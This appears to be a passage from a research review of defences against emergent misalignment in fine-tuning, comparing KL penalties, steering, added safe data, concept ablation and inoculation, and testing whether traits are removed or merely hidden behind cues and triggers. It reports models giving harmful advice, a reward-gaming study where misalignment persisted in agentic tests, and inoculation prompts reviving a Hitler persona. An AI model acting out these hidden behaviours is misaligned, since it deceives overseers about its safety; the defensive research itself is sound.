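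Penalising a few well-chosen features works much better. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a sparse autoencoder to select 20 features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They looked for features that changed during training on bad financial advice, made the original model misaligned when added to its activations, and made the fine-tuned model less misaligned when steered the other way. For features that grow stronger with misalignment, the penalty is

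Σₖ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²

where zₖ is the activity of feature k in the model being trained and zₖ⁰ its activity in the original. If a feature rises from 2 to 5, it adds 9 to the penalty. If it falls to 1, it adds nothing. For features that weaken with misalignment, the penalty applies only to a fall.

Penalising the features from financial advice also worked on six other kinds of bad data. At one penalty strength, emergent misalignment fell by 93% on average, while performance on the narrow tasks fell by about 4% and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalising random features, or features selected only because their activity had changed, helped less or not at all. Ustaomeroglu and Qu report a better trade-off with their method than with a KL penalty, steering or inoculation.

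However, misalignment gradually returned with more passes through the training data, even with a strong penalty. Restoring the original model's activations at the penalised layer removed the misalignment again, and a new search found other features at that layer that could control it. The model had probably learned to become misaligned through features that the penalty did not cover.

### Removing concept directions during training

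Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes an unwanted concept from the activations while the model trains. Researchers first fine-tune a trial model and find the main directions in which its activations differ from the original's. A person or a language model then reads the texts that activate each direction most strongly and picks out the directions that represent the unwanted concept. During the real training run, each activation h at the chosen layers becomes

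h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are the chosen directions, scaled to length 1 and perpendicular to one another. With a single direction v = (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (5, 5) has a projection of 7. Removing it leaves (5, 5) − 7·(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has a projection of 0. The same operation removes the gradient along v at that point, so training gets no signal to strengthen the concept there. The developer stops removing the directions once training is over.

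Bhalla and colleagues contrast this with steering, which changes how much a concept contributes to the training signal but leaves its representation in place. A single direction probably isn't enough, since Grant and colleagues' undefended model still learned malice without the gradient along their malice vector.

According to Schreiber and Goldstein, concept ablation reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models Casademunt and colleagues tested it on, with 24 and 32 billion weights. The main drawback is that the directions have to be interpreted again for each new model. Schreiber and Goldstein propose stopping training early as a simpler defence, since it needs no access to a model's activations.

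### Adding safe data

The simplest way to add safe data is to mix ordinary chat examples evenly through the training set. Kaczér and colleagues chose theirs at random from the harmless part of WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic dataset. In their main experiments, they added about 270 chat examples to 5,400 training examples, or 5%.

They also developed a way to choose the examples. A useful example should be easy for an aligned model to predict and hard for a misaligned one. They score each example by its relative loss gap:

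s = (L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

L_aligned is the aligned model's average loss per answer token. L_mis is the same loss averaged over several models that the researchers deliberately made misaligned. The small number ε stops answers with an unusually low aligned loss from dominating the ranking. If the aligned loss is 1.0, the misaligned loss is 1.5 and ε is 0.1, the score is 0.5/1.1, or about 0.45. If both losses are the same, the score is 0.

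A company would not have seen a new customer's data in advance, so Kaczér and colleagues trained the misaligned models on different datasets from the one under test. Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, which made the model's general answers less coherent, so the researchers dropped answers with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the beginning. They estimate that scoring 10,000 candidates takes 0.7 hours on one graphics processor, while 100 fine-tuning runs, which could all use the selected examples, take 80 hours.

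Another version keeps the added prompts but has the original model write new answers. This on-policy data is closely related to a KL penalty. If answers y come from the original model, the average loss of the model in training is

E[−log p(y)] = H(p₀) + D_KL(p₀ ‖ p)

where H(p₀) measures the original model's own uncertainty and does not change during training. The loss on the added data is therefore lowest when the model hasn't changed on those prompts. This formula compares the two models in the opposite order from the penalty above, but both terms are zero when the models agree. Answers from another source can also pull the model towards that source's style.

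### Bad advice at two model sizes

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 7 and 32 billion weights on four datasets containing insecure code and subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They judged each defence by whether it prevented broad misalignment, let the model learn the narrow task, let it learn unrelated harmless tasks, and kept its answers coherent. The narrow task, giving harmful answers, stands in for whatever a customer might want to teach the model.

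The medical advice results show the conflict between the first two criteria. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to general questions, where lower is better, and to held-out medical questions, where a share close to the undefended model's means the defended model learned the task.

| Defence | General, 7B | Medical, 7B | General, 32B | Medical, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 51.73% | 35.42% | 64.33% |
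| KL penalty | 1.58% | 35.77% | 2.50% | 37.67% |
| Preventative steering | 0.17% | 29.67% | 0.38% | 3.20% |
| Inoculation prompting | 9.75% | 52.47% | 5.79% | 44.59% |
| Random added data | 4.42% | 52.00% | 11.33% | 59.13% |
| Selected added data | 1.48% | 52.35% | 7.89% | 59.20% |
| Original model's answers | 4.50% | 54.03% | 11.38% | 62.73% |

On the 7B model, steering almost eliminated broad misalignment but also blocked over 40% of the narrow behaviour. Incoherent answers to medical questions fell from 32.07% to 2.83%, so steering did not reduce harmful answers by making them incoherent. Inoculation left the narrow behaviour intact but only halved broad misalignment. Selected data came closest to meeting both criteria. Averaged over the four datasets, broad misalignment fell by 97% with steering, 94% with selected data, 91% with the KL penalty and 42% with inoculation.

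This ranking depends partly on the strength of each defence. Kaczér and colleagues used a steering strength of 5. At a strength of 1.5, the medical model gave 1.46% misaligned answers to general questions and 49.53% to medical ones, which is about as good as the result with selected data. Its general answers were also more coherent. No steering strength did as well on legal advice. At a strength of 1, 9.46% of general answers were still misaligned, yet misaligned answers to legal questions had fallen from 22.73% to 13.67%. With selected data, the figures were 0.79% for general questions and 21.73% for legal ones. The case for selected data over steering is therefore much stronger for legal advice than for medical advice.

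Inoculation worked better on the 32B model, reducing broad misalignment by about 80% on average, but it also blocked more of the narrow behaviour. Steering at the strength used for the smaller model nearly eliminated the trained behaviour on the medical task, another sign that settings don't carry over between models.

Added data gave less protection at 32B, but increasing the amount helped. With 50% extra selected data, misaligned answers to general questions fell to 0.42%, while 60.30% of medical answers were still misaligned. With only 5% extra data, selected data had no consistent advantage over random data. For example, broad misalignment after legal training was 4.01% with selected data and 3.21% with random data. The 32B model stayed more coherent when the extra data consisted of the original model's own answers. With 20% extra data of this kind, 0.40% of its general answers were incoherent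 after medical training, compared with 8.35% with selected data.

Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and Kaczér and colleagues used the same tests to help choose the settings. The difference between 1.48% with selected data and 1.58% with the KL penalty, for instance, is far too small to show which works better.

### Tasks that require a large change

Kaczér and colleagues invented arithmetic tasks with altered symbols to test whether a defence blocks harmless learning. In one version, the plus and multiplication signs swap meanings. The expression (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 normally equals 10. Under the new rules, 4 + 2 is 8 and 8 × 2 is 10, so subtracting 2 gives 8.

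Without a defence, the 7B model learned to answer 30 to 38% of questions correctly in the three altered versions. With the KL penalty, it scored 0 to 1%, no better than before training. It still did as well as before on ordinary arithmetic, where the original model's answers were already appropriate. None of the other defences noticeably hurt learning of the altered rules.

Models can still learn some new material under the KL penalty. On questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the original model scored 0%. Fine-tuning raised the score to 41.60% without a defence and 44.55% with the penalty. The results on altered arithmetic may therefore exaggerate how often a KL penalty would interfere with a real customer's task. Steering raised the Faroese score to 48.80%, and five repeated runs confirmed an improvement of about eight points over undefended training. Kaczér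 and colleagues suggest that steering might have reduced overfitting, but they don't know why it helped.

Steering has a different weakness in reinforcement learning, where it can stop the model from learning the task. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3B Qwen2.5 model on school maths problems, with three seeds for each method. Without a defence, its accuracy rose from 66.33% to 90.66%. With the malice vector at a strength of 5, accuracy fell to 38.33%, and even at a strength of 1 it did not improve. This is probably because the steered model has to write its own answers during training, and if steering spoils them, there are few good ones to reward.

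Neither inoculation nor added data had this problem. Accuracy was 91.00% with inoculation and 91.30% with 5% added data. The researchers added the data by alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training on safe examples. A KL penalty with a strength of 0.1 lowered accuracy slightly, to 87.66%, and a strength of 1 lowered it to about 61%. The training data contained nothing that would cause misalignment, so the experiment shows only whether the model could still learn maths.

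### How far the training should spread

Azarbal and colleagues got much worse results from added data. When they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and mixed in about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model's alignment on general questions fell slightly. Giving these examples more weight protected general alignment but weakened the narrow behaviour. A KL penalty calculated on the same examples gave a better trade-off.

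The number of examples cannot explain the disagreement, since Kaczér and colleagues added about as many. The variety of the data might explain it, because Azarbal and colleagues did better with a more diverse set of safety examples. The source of the answers may also matter, because mixing trains the model to imitate the added answers, whereas a KL penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour on those prompts.

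In their second experiment, a small Gemma model became sycophantic after training on maths problems like those of Wichers and colleagues, in which the user was never wrong. Adding examples about the same kind of maths prevented it from agreeing with wrong answers to such problems, but adding examples on more distant subjects did not. A developer who doesn't know where an unwanted trait will appear therefore has good reason to add data on many subjects.

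In Kaczér and colleagues' test, harmful medical advice should stay within medicine. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Inoculation Adapters*, arguing that such a test favours any method that stops learning from spreading, whether or not the trait is unwanted. For example, a developer who teaches a model to answer in French may want French answers on every subject.

Riché and colleagues therefore built nine experiments in which the training data carried one wanted trait and one unwanted trait, both of which could spread. In one, they trained the model on reckless extreme-sports advice written in French, then tested for both French and misalignment on unrelated questions. Of the four existing defences they tried, a KL penalty calculated on ordinary instructions did worst overall, even though they picked the best of three strengths for each experiment. We'd expect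 this, because the penalty discourages any change on unrelated prompts, which is where the French has to appear.

Steering and inoculation gave the best trade-offs of the four methods, and concept ablation was behind them on average, although the uncertainty was large. Riché and colleagues used a version of concept ablation that takes its directions from a model trained on separate examples of the unwanted trait, so the original method might do better or worse. They did not test added data, but adding ordinary English answers would probably discourage French on other subjects much as the KL penalty did.

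### Choosing a defence

The best defence depends mainly on how far the wanted behaviour should spread, how the developer trains the model and what access they have to it. Whichever they choose, they still need to check that the trait isn't just hidden, which can happen when safe data dilutes harmful data.

| Situation | Defence to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The new behaviour should stay within one subject | Varied safe data, selected by loss gap or answered by the original model | Larger models may need much more than 5% |
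| A wanted style should appear on every subject | Steering or inoculation | Either can also block the wanted style |
| The developer can change only the training data | Inoculation or added safe data | Results depend heavily on the prompt's wording or the choice of data |
| Reinforcement learning | Inoculation or added safe data | The maths test did not measure protection against misalignment |
| The task contradicts the original model's usual answers | Added safe data or steering, without a KL penalty on the training examples | Steering needs a suitable strength for each model |
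| Only a few hundred safe examples are available | A KL penalty calculated on those examples | It may stop wanted traits from spreading |
| A sparse autoencoder is available for the model | A penalty on features that control the trait | Misalignment can return during long training |
| Researchers can interpret the model's activations but have no good prompt for the trait | Concept ablation | Someone has to identify the directions again for each model |

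## Testing whether a defence has removed a trait or hidden it

A defended model that scores near zero on held-out questions may have lost the unwanted trait, or it may still show the trait when a prompt resembles its training data. When the trait is misalignment, the second case is called conditional misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found it after three common defences against harmful training data: mixing in harmless examples, training on harmless examples afterwards, and inoculation prompting.

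One of their datasets consists of recipes in which every fish dish contains something poisonous and every other dish is safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix with 20% fish recipes, and it gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most studies of emergent misalignment use. They then moved the same questions to a maritime setting. Misaligned answers rose from 0% to 8.7% when a bored user was on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and from 0% to 4.3% when a user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. These figures exclude answers that were recipes, so the model had learned something broader than poisoning fish. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had not dropped.

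### A test protocol

To find out whether a trait is gone, researchers can ask the same held-out questions under several kinds of prompt.

| Prompt | What a raised rate would mean |
|---|---|
| The usual questions alone | The trait appears without any cue |
| The same questions with a cue from the training data, such as its subject or format | The model shows the trait in contexts like the training data |
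| The same questions with an everyday cue of similar length | Part of the effect comes from adding any sentence at all |
| The inoculation prompt, and prompts similar or opposite to it in meaning | The defence itself has created a trigger |
| Unrelated system prompts | Ordinary use could bring the trait back unexpectedly |

Three control models should also answer under each prompt. The original model shows whether the prompt alone causes bad answers, and a model fine-tuned without the defence shows how much the defence has achieved. A model fine-tuned on harmless data in the same form shows whether fine-tuning of any kind would have had the same effect. This last control matters because a model can learn behaviour that is appropriate in its training data and transfer it to contexts where it is harmful, as *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports.

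Tests of inoculation also need a control model trained with an irrelevant prompt, because *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* found that any fixed training prompt can suppress a trait once the prompt is removed. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) follows much of this protocol. It tests each model without a system prompt and again with the inoculation prompt restored, and it includes a control trained with a neutral prompt that only names the subject.

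Cued tests are easy to misread. If a user mentions a stomach ache and then says they are bored, a model trained on bad medical advice may give bad advice about the stomach ache, which is the narrow behaviour it learned rather than broad misalignment. *ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) therefore used a judge to separate clearly general prompts from those that could pass for requests for expert advice. It also found that about 40% of the undefended model's answers to cued questions were incoherent, mostly because the model responded to the cue and ignored the question. At that rate, if 75% of the coherent answers are misaligned, only about 45% of all answers are coherent and misaligned.

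The undefended model must also show the trait clearly. In Mai and Kaczér's experiment, only 5.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, and 11.8% with a cue, so a defence had little to prevent. Researchers should also check whether the chat template inserts a default system prompt when they supply none, as Qwen2.5's does.

Finally, showing that a rate is close to zero requires a large sample. Dubiński and colleagues usually collected 800 answers per model under each prompt. If none of those answers is misaligned, the 95% Wilson interval still extends to about 0.5%, even if the answers are independent.

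### Mixing in safe data or adding it afterwards

In their main test of mixed data, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on different proportions of insecure code and ordinary conversations with answers written by GPT-4.1. They used at least three seeds for each mix. As a cue, they added a system prompt that asked the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. They excluded answers that contained substantial code.

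Misaligned answers were far more common with the cue. Without it, they stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o with cue | GPT-4.1 with cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% made little difference to GPT-4o's misalignment, and some remained even at 5%. Results on individual questions were less regular than the averages. For example, when the user offered to grant the model a wish, misalignment under the cue sometimes fell as the share of insecure code rose. The overall pattern also held in DeepSeek-V3.1, for insecure code and for bad security advice.

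A simple calculation shows why mixing encourages a model to make its behaviour conditional. Suppose that 20% of the training answers are bad, all of them in coding conversations. A model that ignores the context can do no better than give a bad answer a probability of 0.2 everywhere, which adds

−(0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln 0.8) ≈ 0.50

to its average loss per answer. A model that uses the context to tell the two kinds of conversation apart can avoid this cost entirely. If every training answer is bad, there is no such cost to avoid, and a model can fit the data without paying any attention to context. Mai and Kaczér make the same point in terms of spurious correlation. In the mixed data, the context of the bad answers never appears with a good answer, so the model has no reason to separate the context from the bad behaviour.

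Training on safe data afterwards worked better. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models already trained on insecure code and trained them on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. Misalignment on the standard questions fell almost to zero. With the coding cue it was 0.41%, about ten times as high, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. But 0.41% is only about ten of the 2,400 answers from three models, so it is much weaker evidence of a hidden trait than the results on mixed data. MacDiarmid and colleagues found stronger evidence in a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, in which they gave models that had learned to game their rewards further safety training on chat prompts. The models then behaved well in chat, but up to 70% of their earlier misalignment remained on some tests where they acted as agents.

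Later training can also seem more effective than it is if the safe and harmful answers differ in length, as they did in Rao and colleagues' experiment, so any test of it should match the answers' lengths.

### Inoculation prompts that become triggers

In the original work on emergent misalignment, training on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment if the user in the training data asked for the code for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment can still appear when a prompt resembles those requests. They trained seven GPT-4.1 models on the teaching version, then placed the standard questions inside a similar classroom request, which stated that the answer would contain no deliberate errors. The rate of misaligned answers rose from nearly zero to 7.1%, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording. GPT-4o reached only 0.3%, so the effect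 depends on the model.

Next, they inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code with Tan and colleagues' prompt, which describes a malicious, evil assistant. Tan and colleagues had already suggested that an inoculated model might show the trait only when something in the context triggers it. Harmless system prompts that told the model to be honest or to seek the truth also triggered misaligned answers, although they had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. The rate of misaligned answers reached 31% across all the prompts tested.

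The strongest result came from a dataset that mixes 90 of Betley and colleagues' biographical facts about Adolf Hitler with 3,000 ordinary examples. The questions about Hitler share an unusual formatting instruction, which normally triggers the Hitler persona. With that instruction but no system prompt, models trained without inoculation gave Hitler's name 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated ten models with a prompt about adopting an unexpected character when role-playing. This suppressed the persona in nine of them, and four never gave Hitler's name.

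When the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, the nine models gave the name in nearly every answer. The same prompt had reduced the rate to zero in models trained without inoculation, so inoculation training had turned it into a trigger for the persona. A prompt with the opposite meaning, which told the model never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the persona back at a substantial rate. Some prompts that shared only a few words with the original did too.

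Evaluators have to test the undefended model with every prompt too, because a prompt may bring out the trait even without the defence. For example, a request to be funny when role-playing brought the persona back in up to 90% of answers from some inoculated models and in none from others. The same request also raised the rate from 31% to 69% in models trained without inoculation, so we can't attribute its effect to the defence alone.

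Broad misalignment changed less than the persona did. On the standard questions, the rate was 11% without inoculation, 6% after inoculation, and 13% after inoculation when the inoculation prompt was in the context. A different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known person from the twentieth century, was safer because it completely suppressed the persona by default, and only the prompt itself or close paraphrases brought it back. With only two prompts tested, it is unclear why one was safer.

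### Answers and reasoning from the same model

These inoculated models all learned from answers written by another source. If a model instead writes its own training answers under the inoculation prompt, training on them should change little, because the model would already give similar answers under that prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with 6,000 trivia questions and obviously wrong answers. They discarded answers containing any word that began with "a", because otherwise the model would have had almost nothing to learn from its own writing. They also tried insecure code and bad security advice with a teaching purpose stated in the user's prompt. The table gives the share of misaligned answers when the test included the training prompt or similar wording.

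| Training data and model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia, GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| Wrong trivia, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Wrong trivia, Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| Code for teaching, GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 0% |
| Security advice for teaching, GPT-4.1 | 11.6% | 0% |
| Security advice for teaching, Qwen3-32B | 3.3% | 1.3% |

On-policy data ended the effect for GPT-4.1 in both teaching experiments but barely helped Qwen3-32B on trivia. The DeepSeek and Qwen trivia results in the table come from a longer inoculation prompt and a different filter, so they are not directly comparable with GPT-4.1's. On-policy data helped Qwen more with a filter that made GPT-4.1's answers less like Qwen's own. With that filter, Qwen's rate was 11.5% after training on GPT-4.1's answers and 2.3% after training on its own.

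Dubiński and colleagues also varied how on-policy the training data was. They had five models answer each trivia question, then ranked the answers by how unexpected they were to the model they planned to train, as measured by its loss. Under the inoculation prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 0.2% misaligned answers after training on the most expected answers and 8.7% after training on the second most unexpected. For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 2.7% to 15.8%. A developer can calculate this loss with little compute before training and use a high value as a warning sign.

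Reasoning traces, the text in which a model works towards an answer, had similarly mixed effects. A trace might include a statement that the user wants a wrong answer, which gives a harmless reason for supplying one. After training on Qwen's reasoning and answers, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 6.3% after training on the same data without the reasoning. Qwen3-32B trained on DeepSeek's reasoning still gave misaligned answers 17.0% of the time, a rate no lower than in the earlier trivia experiment without reasoning.

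### Predicting which prompts bring a trait back

No one can test every possible prompt, and known triggers include prompts that look harmless. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, asked whether a model's activations could identify these triggers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 7 and 14 billion weights on five sets of bad advice, using the malicious-assistant prompt as inoculation, and tested them under 18 system prompts. On average, the share of misaligned answers from the inoculated 7B models rose from 1.2% without a system prompt to 48.1% with the inoculation prompt restored.

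For each system prompt t, Kwon and colleagues recorded the activation of the last prompt token before the model began its answer. They compared it with the average activation μ on the inoculated training examples:

a(t) = (1/|Q|) Σ cos(h(q, t), μ)

Here h(q, t) is the activation on question q under system prompt t, and the sum runs over a set of questions Q. They measured misalignment on a separate set, so reusing questions can't explain the result. For comparison, they used a separate model that turns text into lists of numbers to calculate how similar each system prompt was in meaning to the inoculation prompt.

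A repeat of the experiment used maths answers in capitals and a foreign language, with a prompt about capitalisation as inoculation. The table shows rank correlations with how strongly each prompt brought the trait back, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly.

| Trait and model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
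| Capitals, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity did especially badly on capitals, which the test prompts help to explain. An instruction not to write in uppercase is worded much like the inoculation prompt but asks for the opposite, while a request to sound like a town crier never mentions capitals.

The method could save a lot of testing, because a developer could run hundreds of likely system prompts through the model, rank them by similarity and generate answers only for the closest. It requires access to the activations, so customers who fine-tune a closed model through a company's service couldn't use it. Li and colleagues found that misalignment is strongest on prompts near the training data, which supports the same approach. Their measurements use only the original model. Before fine-tuning, distance from the training data had almost no relation to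 how harmful the answers were (a correlation of −0.07), so the pattern came from the training.

The evidence is still limited because Kwon and colleagues chose the prompts by hand, tested only Qwen2.5 models, and did not test whether changing the activations changes the behaviour. A low similarity score can therefore justify testing a prompt later, but it does not show that the prompt is safe.

### Defences tested only on standard questions

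Kaczér and colleagues measured broad misalignment using general questions that contained no cues from the training subject. The 94% reduction they found with selected safe data is good evidence about the model's behaviour on such questions, but we can't infer from it how the model behaves when a user mentions a legal or medical problem before asking one.

Mai and Kaczér, who both worked on that study, later used cues to test safe data as a defence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same kinds of bad advice and added 20% general safe data. Each cue was one sentence about the user's situation, such as changing the passwords at work, followed by a standard question. The table gives the share of coherent answers that were misaligned, pooled over three seeds.

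| Training data | No defence, no cue | Safe data, no cue | No defence, cue | Safe data, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 36.0% | 1.9% | 63.4% | 18.9% |
| Legal | 37.7% | 2.9% | 69.5% | 41.9% |
| Medical | 34.4% | 5.6% | 75.3% | 58.2% |

Everyday cues had much less effect, with rates of 1.1% for the security model, 1.7% for the legal model and 11.7% for the medical model. Most of the increase therefore came from the subject of the cue. The defended models still gave 17.0%, 35.9% and 52.4% misaligned answers on clearly general questions, so the increase was not mainly due to ambiguous questions either. When only 10% of the original data was bad advice, adding safe data lowered the cued rates slightly, from 11.5–22.0% to 7.5–18.3%.

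Mai and Kaczér chose their safe examples at random, so these figures do not directly measure examples selected by their loss gap. But the selected examples came from a similar general collection, and the selection does not add the context of the customer's data. It is safer to assume that selected data has the same weakness until someone tests it with cues. Mai and Kaczér also propose fixing the weakness by putting sentences from the training prompts in front of safe questions.

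The standard questions may be misleading even without cues. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* examines why studies disagree about the effect of adding safe data, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights. No single property of the added data explained the disagreement. Much of it came from the standard questions, which are very short. Lengthening them substantially changed the measured misalignment, so researchers should vary the length of their questions as well as the cues.

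The other defences need the same tests. Dubiński and colleagues did not test KL penalties or preventative steering. Grant and colleagues' steered model was much more malicious under its training system prompt than under a different one, which suggests that steering can also leave a trait that depends on the prompt.

### How much protection remains

Dubiński and colleagues accept that a defence can be worth having even if it leaves some conditional misalignment. The defences often eliminate misalignment on ordinary prompts, and they usually reduce it on prompts with cues too. In one comparison, GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 64.1% of the time to questions with a classroom cue, compared with 8.0% when the training prompts had presented the code as teaching material.

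How much a defence helps in practice depends on how often users' prompts contain a cue. If a share f of prompts do, the overall rate of misaligned answers is

(1 − f)u + fc

where u is the rate without a cue and c is the rate with one. Mai and Kaczér's results for medical advice give these values:

| Prompts with a medical cue | No defence | Safe data | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.4% | 5.6% | 84% |
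| 10% | 38.5% | 10.9% | 72% |
| 50% | 54.9% | 31.9% | 42% |
| 100% | 75.3% | 58.2% | 23% |

The reply is therefore convincing when a general chatbot's training data contained a little bad medical advice by accident. It is much less convincing when a company fine-tunes a model on medical data to answer medical questions, because nearly all of the company's users will supply the cue.

Some inoculated models also resist prompts that might have been expected to trigger misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, inoculation lowered misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and part of the protection remained even when the test included the inoculation prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result from reinforcement learning. Adding a set of instructions to every test prompt increased misalignment most steeply in undefended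 models, noticeably in models with a related defence called inoculation midtraining, and hardly at all in models with inoculation prompting. The instructions may not resemble the inoculation prompt, though, so this result is weaker evidence about the prompts most likely to act as triggers.

The Hitler persona is the clearest case in which a defence made a trait worse under some prompts. Inoculation raised the behaviour's frequency from 31% to near certainty whenever the inoculation prompt returned. Few developers would deploy a model with that exact prompt, but they do write system prompts about role-play, and their customers may write others. A developer who uses inoculation should therefore test the model under the system prompts it will have in deployment.

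## Inoculation methods that keep wanted traits and limit re-elicitation

Plain inoculation can block wanted traits, and its prompt can bring the unwanted trait back. Dymkiewicz and colleagues trace both faults to using one prompt for every training example. Suppose a developer trains a model on French answers in capital letters, all under a prompt that asks for capitals. Nothing in the data shows that the model should still answer in French without the prompt, or that it should stop using capitals under other prompts.

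### Stratified inoculation

Dymkiewicz and colleagues introduced stratified inoculation in September 2026. It supplies the missing contrast with a few examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one, such as French answers with normal capitalisation.

From about 5,000 training examples, the developer sets aside 250 (5%) that almost certainly lack the unwanted trait. The developer repeats each of these clean examples about five times, so that they make up 25% of the training run, and drops some of the other examples to keep the run the same length. The clean examples get varied prompts that do not ask for the trait. Some are neutral, such as "You are a helpful assistant.", and some state an unrelated fact, such as that honey keeps for a long time. Others ask for the opposite behaviour or tell the model to reject the inoculation prompt. The remaining examples get the inoculation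 prompt as usual.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested this on six pairs of traits, with three seeds each. The table compares it with plain inoculation on data that includes the same 250 clean examples. Leakage is the average score for the unwanted trait under six kinds of prompt that don't ask for it. All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait | Wanted, plain | Wanted, stratified | Leakage, plain | Leakage, stratified |
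|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | Self-introduction | Sycophancy | 93.6 | 95.4 | 50.7 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | French | Capitals | 52.9 | 71.2 | 31.1 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stating its confidence | Poetic style | 67.9 | 81.0 | 21.0 | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Historical background | Dangerous sports advice | 76.7 | 83.0 | 62.5 | 31.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Technical terms | Harmful financial advice | 87.9 | 80.1 | 79.1 | 28.6 |
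| Llama 3.1 70B | Conditional guidance | Dangerous medical advice | 82.9 | 90.2 | 72.9 | 29.7 |

Leakage fell in all six cases. The wanted trait became stronger in five, although the gains for self-introduction and historical background could be due to chance. In the sixth, OLMo used fewer technical terms. Some of the remaining leakage existed before fine-tuning, since Mistral Small already scored 27.8 for sycophancy under a standard prompt. The financial result is less reassuring, because a model trained only on clean answers had a leakage of 3.9.

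Emergent misalignment also fell, from 28.5% to 12.6% after training on the financial data, from 11.0% to 2.1% on the sports data, and from 29.3% to 10.6% on the medical data. These rates cover only coherent answers, which made up about 36% of the stratified financial model's output.

A simpler version, selective inoculation, gives the clean examples one ordinary prompt and does not repeat them. In the French experiment, this raised the score for French from 52.9 to 64.8 but barely reduced the leakage of capitals, from 31.4 to 28.9. With varied prompts, leakage fell to 9.8. For poetic style, a single ordinary prompt increased leakage from 19.8 to 29.8. The clean examples also have to show the wanted trait. When they were ordinary answers without French or capitals, the model used no more French than before training.

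A developer with 250 clean examples could also discard the rest of the data. Training on the clean examples once gave about the same average leakage as stratified inoculation. But the model learned only 56% as much of the wanted trait as it would have from a fully clean dataset, compared with 97% for stratified inoculation. Repeating the 250 examples twenty times raised the 56% to 91% and lowered leakage further, but in the financial experiment a validity check rejected 287 of that model's 600 answers as corrupted. Keeping the flawed examples therefore mainly helps the model learn the wanted trait.

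### Mistakes in choosing clean examples

Labelling a bad example as clean does far more damage than labelling a clean example as bad. The mislabelled bad example appears about five times under ordinary prompts, which teaches the model to show the trait by default, whereas the mislabelled clean example only gets an inoculation prompt it didn't need. Dymkiewicz and colleagues measured the difference by swapping answers between the two groups.

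| Share of the group mislabelled | Leakage with bad examples labelled clean | Leakage with clean examples labelled bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 5% | 29.7 | 21.7 |
| 25% | 43.8 | 20.9 |
| 50% | 58.9 | 20.1 |

Just 5% of the clean group is about a dozen examples. A developer should therefore inoculate every doubtful example, even if that leaves few clean ones. The errors in this test were random, though, whereas a real classifier might consistently miss the subtlest bad examples.

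After stratified inoculation, the original prompt still triggers the trait. Under that prompt, the French model wrote 90.6% of its letters in capitals. Dymkiewicz and colleagues weakened the trigger by replacing some of the bad answers under that prompt with clean ones. Replacing half of them roughly halved the trait under that prompt. They also tried adding a clause to the prompt saying that the instruction applies only when a certain password is present. The developer can then block the password in users' messages.

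### A token that users cannot type

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, found that such a password lock is easy to get around, often just by typing the password in capitals or square brackets. Their method, from November 2026, replaces the English prompt with a new token, ⟨z⟩, that has no typed equivalent.

A model stores a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Africa and Holmes add two rows for ⟨z⟩, one for reading the token and one for writing it, and start them as copies of the rows for "thing". They then teach the token to mean the unwanted trait, using about 1,000 pairs of answers to the same request, one with the trait and one without. For instance, the model has to say whether an answer contains ⟨z⟩, or which of two answers contains more of it. Only the new rows v change, to minimise

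−mean log P(a | q) + 0.1 Σ max(0, ‖v‖ − m)²

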